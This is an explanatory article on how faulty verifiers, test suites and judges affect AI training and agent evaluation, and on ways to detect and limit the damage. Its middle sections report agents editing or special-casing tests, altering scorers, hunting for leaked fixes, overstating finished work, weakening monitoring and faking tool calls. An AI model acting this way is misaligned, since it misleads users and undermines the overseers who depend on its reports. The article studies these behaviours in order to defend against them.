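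Real verifiers' errors follow patterns. If the errors were random, none of the verifiers in the table should make a model worse, because every J is well above zero. One verifier rejected 49 per cent of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6 per cent of those to the easiest quarter. An audit of mathematics checkers found one that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. This is a real case of a wrong answer that always passes, although a model would have to learn to miss by exactly one to benefit.

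A verifier's error rate can also depend on which model's answers it judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that accepted 32 per cent of wrong answers from weak models and 83 per cent of those from strong models. That comparison did not involve training, and they found almost no direct measurements of how a verifier's errors change as the model it trains improves.

False rejections also make training less effective. When researchers used a second model to recover right answers that a rule-based program had rejected, the trained model's average score rose from 51.8 to 54.5 per cent. The answer key can also be wrong. In one experiment, replacing correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes lowered the score by 1.5 points when researchers replaced 10 per cent of the references, and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

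### A leaky test suite that did little damage

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Chuyifei Zhang, July 2026) measures how errors in an existing test suite affect training. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python exercises from MBPP, in two sets of five runs with 400 updates per run. One set rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per exercise. The other replaced those tests with the extra ones from MBPP+, about 105 per exercise. The two sets were otherwise the same.

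Zhang fixed the main questions and the rules for answering them before seeing the results. Under one rule, the models trained on the original tests could do up to 1.5 percentage points worse on new exercises before the difference counted as harm. Zhang used the extra tests to grade both groups of models on 128 new exercises from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+.

The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but the models trained with those tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the others on the new exercises. The upper limit of the uncertainty, 0.75 points, was half the margin. Both groups improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+.

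Some of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found real bugs in 47.6 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 61 per cent because the false passes were concentrated in a few exercises. In the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the exercise did not allow, expected a different convention or ran out of time. The share of real bugs fell from 69 to 60 and then to 48 per cent as Zhang revised the classification rules. In repeats with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B, the share was 45 and 63 per cent respectively, though Zhang checked the Llama programs less thoroughly.

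False passes rose only from 14.5 per cent of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training to 15.2 per cent in the last. This counts against the strongest claims about false passes. The errors were systematic, so the same wrong program would pass every time, and if such errors always pulled a model towards the mistakes they reward, false passes should have become noticeably more common. Zhang again found no growth in new runs that were twice as long and used the other two models. The evidence is good for DeepSeek-Coder but weak for Llama, where the test would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63 per cent of the time.

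The models' mistakes seem to predate the training. On most of the exercises that produced many false passes, the untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. The original tests also accepted nearly all correct work. Of the programs that passed the extra tests, only 1.4 per cent failed the original ones. A false pass therefore got the same reward as a correct program in the same group, and rarely a higher one, so training did not favour the wrong program when a group contained both. All the passing programs were wrong in only about 12 per cent of the groups that had any.

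Unlike the "python" trigger, the bugs were also specific to particular exercises. On the exercise that produced false passes most persistently, all 55 buggy programs were different. A mistake that passes the tests for one exercise probably doesn't help with the next, so the model had no general trick to learn.

The small difference is only limited evidence that bad tests do little harm, because training improved the models by only about two points across all the new exercises, which left little improvement to spoil. The study cannot rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be more than a third of that gain. For Llama on the MBPP exercises alone, it cannot rule out a loss above 1.5 points.

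An average could also hide worse results on particular kinds of exercise. On new exercises whose original tests were leaky, Qwen models trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse than the others. Zhang looked for this difference only after seeing the data, and a few exercises account for most of it. DeepSeek-Coder models trained on the original tests did 1.4 points better than the others, so neither figure is reliable.

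All three models were small and wrote short functions in a single attempt. They could not edit the tests, and Zhang found no sign that they were trying to cheat them. Models that learn to cheat on purpose may behave differently, and in other research the cheating spread to unrelated behaviour. The experiment also doesn't cover agents that work through many steps. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the verifiers used for such agents but no studies of how the verifiers' errors affect training.

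Real verifiers have done much more damage when one trick worked on every problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a judging model that could be fooled by phrases that people often use to begin an explanation. After another model was trained against this judge, 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With a different judge, training on mathematics problems collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers.

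### When random rewards seem to work

According to the theory, a model should learn nothing from rewards unrelated to its answers, because J is then zero. *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, reported an exception. As Gupta and Joshi summarise it, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

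The gains mostly did not extend to other models or other problems. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on problems from the 2025 round of AIME, an American mathematics competition. In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, training with a verifier that accepted half of all answers regardless of quality improved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.6 points on Python problems.

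Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a limit in the training program on how far one update can change the probability of an answer. They argue that clipping favours what the model is already likely to write, so even random rewards strengthen existing habits. One of Qwen's habits is to reason about mathematics in the style of a computer program, which seems to help it on MATH-500.

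Later researchers suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. A third group calculated that clipping had too small an effect to explain the improvement. They also found gains in some models outside the Qwen family and attributed them to the strength of the model.

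Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Prior exposure to the problems explains well why the gains were large on MATH-500 and mostly absent on AIME 2025, but it explains less well why some other models improved. None of the explanations requires that the random rewards taught the model any mathematics.

A rising score is poor evidence that a verifier is good enough, since the score might have risen even if the verdicts were useless. The problem is widespread because 44 of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

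Zhang's experiment is better controlled than most, because it compared two verifiers directly and repeated the comparison on models from other families. But MBPP is an old benchmark, and the models may have seen many of its exercises. If most of the two-point improvement came from reinforcing what the models had already learned, better tests would have added little, and the two groups would have finished close together even if the leaky tests gave a poor training signal. The experiment did not include a third group trained on random rewards, which would have tested this possibility.

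## When does an agent exploit a flawed check instead of being fooled by it?

A false pass looks the same whether or not the agent knew its work was wrong. The HumanEval program that turns 2.5 into 2 passes because the tests contain no decimals. One agent might write that program because it believes the input will never contain decimals. Another might write it out of habit, because its training rewarded whatever passed. A third might notice that the tests contain no decimals, realise that the user needs the program to handle them, and leave that out because the program will pass anyway.

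Only the first agent is mistaken. Researchers call the behaviour of the other two *reward hacking*, which means earning a verifier's approval without doing the intended task. Once someone adds a test with decimals, the first agent has what it needs to write a correct program, but the second may repeat its habit on the next task, and the third may look for another gap in the tests. The second and third explanations can both be true, since wrong rewards can teach a model to look for gaps.

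### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents exploit tests by giving them tasks they cannot pass honestly. It uses 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming exercises, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests so that they contradicted the task description. In one version, a single test expected a wrong value. In the other, an added test expected a different result for the same input as an existing test, so the tests also contradicted each other. For SWE-bench, *ImpossibleBench* kept an altered test only if both the developers' solution and the untouched code failed it.

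Agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit several times with feedback on what had failed. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that obeyed would score zero. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong value. On the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and o3 passed 49 per cent. The rates were much lower on the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent of those with one wrong value.

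The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 often left the tests alone and wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases or interfered with how the program compared values.

A pass in this experiment proves that the program violates the description, but not that the agent knew it did. In one task, the agent had to make Django, a web framework, use the current names of two database settings instead of the outdated ones. The altered test expected an outdated name to take priority over the current one when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and said it was preserving compatibility with older programs. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse. Claude Opus 4, which was checking the work for cheating, accepted the explanation.

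Contradictory tests leave less room for misunderstanding, because the same call cannot return two different results, however the agent reads the description. GPT-5's 54 per cent on these tests is therefore better evidence of exploitation than its 76 per cent.

The researchers also let agents abandon a task by submitting a phrase asking for human help. With this option, GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Both models could evidently recognise many of the contradictions, so failure to notice them is a poor explanation for most of their earlier passes. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

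The wording of the prompt also mattered. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92 per cent under the loosest prompt and 1 per cent under the strict one. The loosest prompt told the model to pass all the tests, so in some of those passes GPT-5 might have been obeying a confusing request. But it still passed more than 85 per cent when the prompt asked only for a program matching the description.

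### What agents write about their own cheating

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated even on tasks that had honest solutions, by altering the scoring program or copying an answer that the scorer had already calculated. METR found this cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. o3 could read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, which may have made cheating easier and suggested the idea. The difference could also have other causes, since the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder and METR ran them with different software.

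After o3 planned to copy the scorer's answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered "no" every time, although it reliably answered "yes" on some other tasks. These answers show that o3 could tell whether a plan followed the user's intention when asked, but not that it had considered this when it made the plan.

Reasoning written before the action is better evidence. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined reward hacking episodes from tasks in which a test conflicted with the specification. In 454 of 467 episodes (97 per cent), both judges found that the agent's reasoning had recognised the conflict, so few of these agents were simply mistaken. In 34 per cent, the agent described its approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35 per cent it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

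Missing reasoning is harder to interpret. In other experiments, METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always revealed the clue to an automatic monitor. But a simple exploit may need no written reasoning, especially if the model learned it as a habit. METR also warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat without writing the plan in its reasoning, in which case the lack of a written plan would be weak evidence that the model wasn't cheating.

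Clearer instructions did not stop o3 from planning to cheat. METR added different instructions to one task and ran it 20 times with each. Telling the model to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that this prompt was somewhat contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

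METR's evaluations do not reward a model for a high score, so METR regards the cheating as behaviour the model learned when cheating earned rewards in training. On that view, o3 belongs in both categories, because its training shaped the behaviour and on many tasks it could tell that the behaviour was not what the user wanted.

### Searching for answers after the leaks are closed

An agent can find the developers' fix for a SWE-bench-style task in the project's stored history if whoever prepared the task left later versions of the code there. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed the later history and blocked internet access. Nine models then attempted 20 tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three runs per task. The models could read the code but not change it.

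Nearly every model still looked for the answer. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui treats as a baseline, did so on at most one task, where checking the installed software was part of the job. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of the other eight models searched for the answer. The models typically tried to solve the task honestly first. When they got stuck, they searched the project's history, then its internal storage, and then the rest of the disk. Gui lists the types of search observed for each model and task, but not how often each occurred.

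In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the original copy of the project. After every search failed, it made its own plan. GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that the developers had fixed the bug, tried to download their code, and then worked out a fix by analysis.

Gui believes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it did not examine or vary how the models were trained. A model without this habit might also search, since only a search would reveal that the leaks are closed. Some of the behaviour may also be innocent. Programmers often look for an existing fix, and Gui's most serious category includes listing installed libraries, which can be ordinary preparation for a repair.

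Agents tended to search more on harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results are compatible. An honest attempt at an ordinary task is more likely to stall when the task is hard, but an honest attempt at an impossible task always fails, and an agent that understands the code well will find it easier to satisfy the altered test.

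Cursor, a company that sells a programming tool, audited SWE-bench Pro for such leaks and found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of its successful attempts. When Cursor removed the leaks by sealing the history and restricting internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. If the model had needed every fix it retrieved, its score would have fallen by about 55 points instead of 14. A drop in score therefore measures how much a model depended on leaks, and it can be much smaller than the share of tasks on which the model used them.

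Cursor's result is also a reason for caution about Gui's nearly clean record for Claude Opus 4.8. Gui counted routine browsing of the history as honest work, and the sealed environment contained no fix to find, so the same model may still take an answer when one is easy to reach.

### When cheating in training spreads

A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks may also start to misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it on programming environments with exploitable flaws, taken from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat, and in separate tests it also feigned agreement with its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users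 and tried to sabotage code.

Standard safety training made the model behave well in tests that resembled chat conversations, but not in tests where it acted as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked better, as did more varied safety training. *Inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions describe cheating as acceptable, also worked. The model still learns to cheat, but this no longer seems to lead to other misbehavior, perhaps because it isn't learning to break a rule.

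*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the main result in a simple, openly available environment, with four or five training runs per setting. Reward hacking again increased other misbehaviour, and both inoculation prompting and environments without the flaw reduced it. Training the model on invented documents meant to have the same effect as inoculation prompting did not work, even though behavioural tests suggested that the model had adopted the intended belief.

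Other faulty test suites may not have these effects. Anthropic's researchers told the model how to cheat and chose environments where cheating was possible. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning on about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit produced less cheating than the researchers expected. When they trained models directly on examples of cheating, the GPT-OSS family carried it over to other programming problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 family. They did not test for sabotage or deception, but their results suggest that findings from one family of models may not apply to another. In Chuyifei Zhang's experiment with leaky tests, described earlier, the small models showed no sign of trying to cheat.

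*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies for the misbehaviour can hide it until something in the context triggers it. A model could then pass researchers' post-training tests and still misbehave in a different setting.

### When the agent's own report is the misleading check

When a user relies on an agent's final message instead of inspecting its work, the agent acts as a verifier of its own work. Its report can be false even if every check it ran was accurate. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent had to replace text boxes with a drop-down list on a web page. It changed one form, the program built without errors, and the agent reported that "All changes are in place". The page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes, which a successful build could not have revealed.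 In that study, 69.3 per cent of the unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had achieved.

Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for such reports in ordinary use. Her team at Transluce, an organisation that studies AI behaviour, had a language model check about 8,600 programming sessions for "overselling", meaning claims of success that were overconfident, misleading or false. Some sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent or had significant consequences. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

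Severe overselling occurred in 1.8 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 per cent of Transluce's own. Agents seriously weakened a review or monitoring process without permission in 1.9 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions and none of Transluce's. This difference is a reason not to treat 2 per cent as a general rate. The figures also exclude milder cases, and the judge's rubric was designed particularly to avoid false accusations in severe ones.

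*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found far more false reports in a harder setting. In its benchmark, OverclaimBench, agents are asked to review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report the scope of their review. The files fit within each model's memory, and nothing obstructs the work. The researchers planted defects in the files and used the log of tool calls to see what each agent had read. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

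Twelve models carried out 1,140 reviews, and 67.9 per cent of these missed at least one file completely. The agent claimed to have covered everything in 52.8 per cent of the incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 27.5 per cent. In total, 80.4 per cent of incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Agents falsely claimed to have reviewed all the files 409 times and actually did so 366 times. Even if they reported all 366 full reviews, 53 per cent of their claims of a full review would be false. For other verifiers, the equivalent measure is the share of passes that are wrong.

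| Coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and said so | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as those that covered every file. The honest agents in the last row missed even more, so the false claim itself does not cause the misses. Agents reported 83 per cent of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2 per cent when they had not. But users who are falsely told that a review was complete do not know to look further, as they would if told it was partial.

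Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the scenarios demanding, with large sets of files, because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. They caution against applying the rates to all agent work. Their definition of overclaiming doesn't require intent, so an agent may have lost track of what it had read, learned in training that confident reports score well, or known that the claim was false. OpenAI has blamed graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful for o3's earlier false claims about its own actions. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were misleading.

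Agents can mislead one another in the same way. In a further 1,200 reviews, the researchers either required or prohibited *subagents*, which are agents that do part of the work and report back. Requiring them increased the number of complete reviews. But when a review with subagents was incomplete, the final report did not disclose the gap 83 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The main agent may have been fooled itself. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

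OverclaimBench could detect false reports because it had an accurate log of what each agent did. Agents have attacked that kind of evidence too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding the evaluation's scorer. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked tool calls.

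## How can a misleading check be detected and its harm limited?

Before an agent relies on a verifier, developers can test it on results they already know to be right or wrong. Once the agent is at work, they can audit the results the verifier has accepted. Some false passes will escape both the test and the audit, so the harm also depends on what the agent is allowed to do with a verdict.

### Trial runs

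The easiest way to check a new test is to run it before anyone fixes the bug. If it passes while the bug is still there, it can't show that a fix worked. This catches scripts that always print "passed" and tests that never compare anything.

A developer can also run the whole evaluation with an agent that does nothing, to find the tasks it passes. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for a cancellation that the rules forbid. The booking should stay unchanged, so an agent that crashes at the start would pass. A pass on this task means little unless the evaluation also checks something else, such as whether the agent gave the customer a correct explanation.

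Running a verifier on a known good solution can reveal faults. If the solution fails, the verifier or the test environment is faulty. But this check misses tests that are too narrow when the same person wrote the solution and the tests. For example, one SWE-bench test requires a function called `get_annotation`, so it accepts the developer's own fix but rejects a correct fix that uses another name. A second correct solution, written by someone who has not seen the first, would expose the problem.

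A verifier can pass all these trials and still accept wrong results. The crash check for PHP's `range()` function rejects the original program and accepts the developers' repair, but it also accepts the patch that leaves the faulty sum in place. Agents produce many such partly correct results, so a developer needs to test the verifier on more than one wrong result.

### Planting bugs

*Mutation testing* automatically makes small changes to correct code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered copy, or *mutant*. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that at least one test rejects.

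A correct function for returning the positive numbers in a list keeps every number x for which x > 0. In test A, the input is [−1, 2, 5] and the expected output is [2, 5]. In test B, the input is [0, 1, 2.5] and the expected output is [1, 2.5].

| Change to the function | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps x ≥ 0 | Passes | Fails |
| Keeps x > 1 | Passes | Fails |
| Keeps x ≠ 0 | Fails | Passes |
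| Keeps x < 0 | Fails | Fails |
| Converts the numbers it keeps to integers | Passes | Fails |

Test A alone has a mutation score of 40 per cent, and the two tests together have 100 per cent. The mutants that survive test A show that it lacks a zero, a one and a decimal. *Code coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run, would not have shown this, because the function's rule fits on one line and test A already runs that line.

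The score depends on which bugs the program plants. If it makes only the first four changes, which all alter the comparison, a single test with the list −1, 0, 1, 2 gets a perfect score. Yet that test accepts the conversion to integers, the mistake a language model made on this problem. A mutation score gives the false pass rate for planted bugs, and the rate for an agent's own mistakes may be quite different.

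Researchers have long disagreed about whether mutation scores predict the detection of real bugs. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) cites an earlier study, mostly of tests written by people, in which the relationship largely disappeared among test suites of the same size. The paper repeats the analysis with 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 pieces of code from Java projects, each with a real bug and a known fix.

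When the models saw the fixed code, mutation scores helped to show which models' tests would catch the real bug if someone introduced it later, even among suites of equal size. When the models saw the buggy code and had to expose the bug, coverage was an unreliable guide and the mutation score was meaningless. Mutation testing uses only tests that pass on the unaltered code, so it discards any test that fails because it has found the bug.

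An agent that writes tests for its own new program is in the second situation. For example, the model that misread "between 1 and 5" wrote both a program and a test that exclude 1 and 5. If a mutant included them, the test would reject it, and the mutation score would count the correct program as a caught bug. Mutation testing is therefore better suited to checking a test suite against code that people already trust, before an agent starts to change that code.

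### Auditing a sample of passes

To measure false passes in actual use, a developer can draw a random sample of the results that the verifier accepted and have someone judge them by a stricter standard. If the true wrong share of passes is w, the chance of finding no errors in n results is (1 − w)<sup>n</sup>. The largest w that would still produce a clean sample 5 per cent of the time is

w = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>,

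which is roughly 3/n. For 60 results, it is 4.9 per cent. Sixty passes without an error therefore still allow a true wrong share of about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With one error in 60, the upper limit is 7.7 per cent, and with three it is 12.4 per cent.

The sample size needed depends on how much harm an error does. Under the break-even rule, an agent can ship every result that passes the check only if the share of those results that are wrong is below b/(b + c), where b is the benefit of a right result and c is the harm from a wrong one.

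| Cost of a wrong result, if a right one is worth 1 | Highest acceptable wrong share | Audited passes needed, all of them right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 14 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 62 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 302 |

A small audit can justify shipping low-risk work automatically. If one error cancels out a hundred successes, few teams will be able to check enough results by hand to justify doing so.

These limits assume that the auditor makes no mistakes. If the auditor overlooks a fifth of the wrong results, the limit for 60 clean passes rises from 4.9 to 6.1 per cent. Running the same kind of test again does not count as an audit, because a systematic error would produce the same verdict.

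The sample has to come from the agent's own passes, because a figure from another agent reflects that agent's success rate and typical mistakes. Even giving an agent extra information can change the figure, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.0 saw the programs that triggered the Go crashes. A new model, a new prompt or a higher limit on attempts is therefore a reason to repeat the audit. During training the agent changes with every update, so a single audit at the start soon goes out of date.

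An audit of passes also can't reveal false rejections. For those, someone has to look at a sample of the refused results.

### Reading the state, not the reply

A tool's reply can differ from its effect, so a developer can have a program check the effect. Mansoor and colleagues start from a *postcondition*, a statement about the data that is true only if the action had its full effect. When the action is activating a customer's account, the postcondition requires that the status is "active" and that an activation time exists. For an invoice, it requires a row with the right invoice number and amount. A weaker condition, such as requiring only that some row exists, would accept an invoice that the server had only partly saved.

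When a reply is unclear, the program waits briefly and reads the data. If the postcondition holds, it reports success, and if it doesn't, the program sends the request again. If the verdict is "unknown", the program waits and reads again, because a server may take a moment to show a change it has already made. Each request carries an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the server recognise and ignore repeats.

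This method, *verify-before-retry*, reduced duplicate actions in the office tasks described earlier. With the most frequent faults, it also raised the success rate on the customer task from 64 to 100 per cent. A separate comparison shows that the benefit came from checking rather than retrying. Agents that retried without checking succeeded about 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for agents that checked first and retried only if necessary, and about 80 per cent for agents that checked but never retried. The last two figures are too close to rank those methods on so few runs.

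The published procedure can miss silent faults because it reads the data only after an unclear reply and accepts a reply of "success" at once. To catch a false success report, a developer would have to run the same check after successes too. If the check reads an out-of-date copy of the data, it may wrongly report that a completed action failed, and the agent will repeat the action. Someone also has to write each postcondition by hand.

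### Withholding a suspect answer

If an agent only asks a question, its request changes nothing that a program could inspect afterwards. Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and tests whether a service's answers are consistent. Suppose a catalogue contains 120 human samples, 45 of them from the liver, and the agent asks for the number of human liver samples. SilentGuard also requests the number of human samples that are not from the liver and the total number of human samples. A sound service returns 45, 75 and 120, and the first two add up to the third. A service that fails to apply the organ filter returns 120 each time, so the first two add up to 240 instead of 120.

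SilentGuard repeats a failed request once. If the numbers still don't add up, it withholds the count, and the agent may report only a count that has passed the check. Some of its other checks come from patterns in earlier replies, such as the usual range of a value. Those patterns can be wrong, so when a reply breaks one, SilentGuard only attaches a warning.

The table gives the results for seven open-weight models when the catalogue was faulty.

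| What happened to a suspect count | Wrong answers | Correct answers | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| Withheld | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

The warning without that permission, described earlier, left 70.1 per cent of answers wrong. Withholding left at most 4 per cent wrong on every model. The agents did not find the right count more often, so almost all of the improvement came from declining to answer. When the catalogue worked properly, they were right 84.9 per cent of the time with or without SilentGuard.

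To be effective, the judging model had to both see the extra queries and be able to block answers. With both, it left 6.1 per cent wrong, compared with 70.8 per cent when it could block answers but did not see the queries, and 71.2 per cent when it saw the queries but could only advise.

Hiding the rejected number from agents also mattered. In one variant, SilentGuard refused a bad count but left it visible, and up to 25 per cent of answers were wrong, depending on the model. Some agents kept sending different queries until one passed the check. Retrying against a test suite produces false passes in the same way. With three GPT-5.6 models, this variant left 34 per cent of answers wrong on average, compared with at most 1.4 per cent for any of them when SilentGuard withheld the number.

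Turning a silent fault into a visible error can work even better. In the earlier test, where the documentation of real scientific services contained a wrong filter name, a simple program checked each request against the service's published list of filters and rejected unknown names. This cut wrong answers from 89.8 to 21.0 per cent. It also raised correct answers from 3.5 to 70.8 per cent, because an agent that learns a name is wrong can look for the right one. SilentGuard, which includes this check, did no better than the check alone. Neither detects a misspelt filter inside a longer search phrase.

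Automatic repair is riskier. Another variant calculated a replacement count using a different method. On six new types of fault, it returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, while SilentGuard returned 41 correct and 53 wrong. The variant labelled 49 of its wrong counts as verified, so a user could not have told them from the correct ones.

### Blocking a forbidden action

A tool can do what an agent asks and report it accurately even when the request breaks a rule. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied an airline's customer-service agent in the benchmark τ²-bench. The agent's tools will cancel any existing booking, even if the airline's policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78 per cent of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool error.

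One safeguard is a *gate*, a short program that runs before the agent changes any data. A gate reads the booking, applies one written rule, and lets the request through or blocks it with a reason. It uses no language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same request. It ignores what the customer claims. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 trials, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16.

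Four gates raised the success rate over 50 tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. In a repeat with three times as many runs, the rate rose from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, and the true gain could be close to zero. They also developed and tested the gates on the same tasks, so the benefit on new tasks may be smaller.

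Gates help only where the tools don't already enforce the rules. In a shop simulation whose tools refuse forbidden requests, success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent with gates. The difference could be chance, but a faulty gate blocked some corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. A blocked agent also does not always recover. On one airline task, the agent ran into the same gate repeatedly and failed all five times.

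### Correcting the rewards in training

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can adjust the rewards that it gives during training. As before, t is the true pass rate, f the false pass rate and J the difference between them. The *backward correction* of Cai and colleagues replaces each reward r, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a refusal, with

r̂ = (r − f) / J.

If right answers pass at a rate of t = 0.9 and wrong answers at a rate of f = 0.2, then J = t − f = 0.7. The corrected reward is (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.14 for a pass and (0 − 0.2)/0.7 = −0.29 for a rejection. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers earn 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The correction requires knowing both error rates, and when J is small, dividing by it greatly enlarges every reward and makes training unstable.

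The *forward correction* needs only the true pass rate. It gives each answer the weight

w = 1 − t after a pass, and w = −t after a refusal.

When t is 0.9, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. Right answers then average 0 and wrong answers average −J, here −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and because the probabilities of all answers add up to 100 per cent, right answers become more likely.

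Simply inserting these numbers into GRPO would change nothing, because both corrections only shift and stretch the original rewards. GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the group's average and the stretch when it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with one passing answer and three rejected ones, the passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73 whether a pass earns 1 or 1.14. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the division by the standard deviation, and for the forward correction they also skip subtracting the average.

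One way to estimate the true pass rate t, the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts, is to use a rule-based program as the main verifier and have a small language model recheck a random sample of the answers it rejects. Suppose the program accepts 300 answers and rejects 700. If the model rechecks 70 of the rejected answers and finds 5 of them correct, the program has probably rejected about 50 correct answers in all, so t is about 300/350, or 86 per cent. The estimate assumes that the program accepts almost no wrong answers and that the model is right when it overturns a rejection.

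The table gives average scores on six sets of mathematics problems, with one attempt per problem.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based program | Language model as judge | Program, with overturned refusals rewarded | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
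| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

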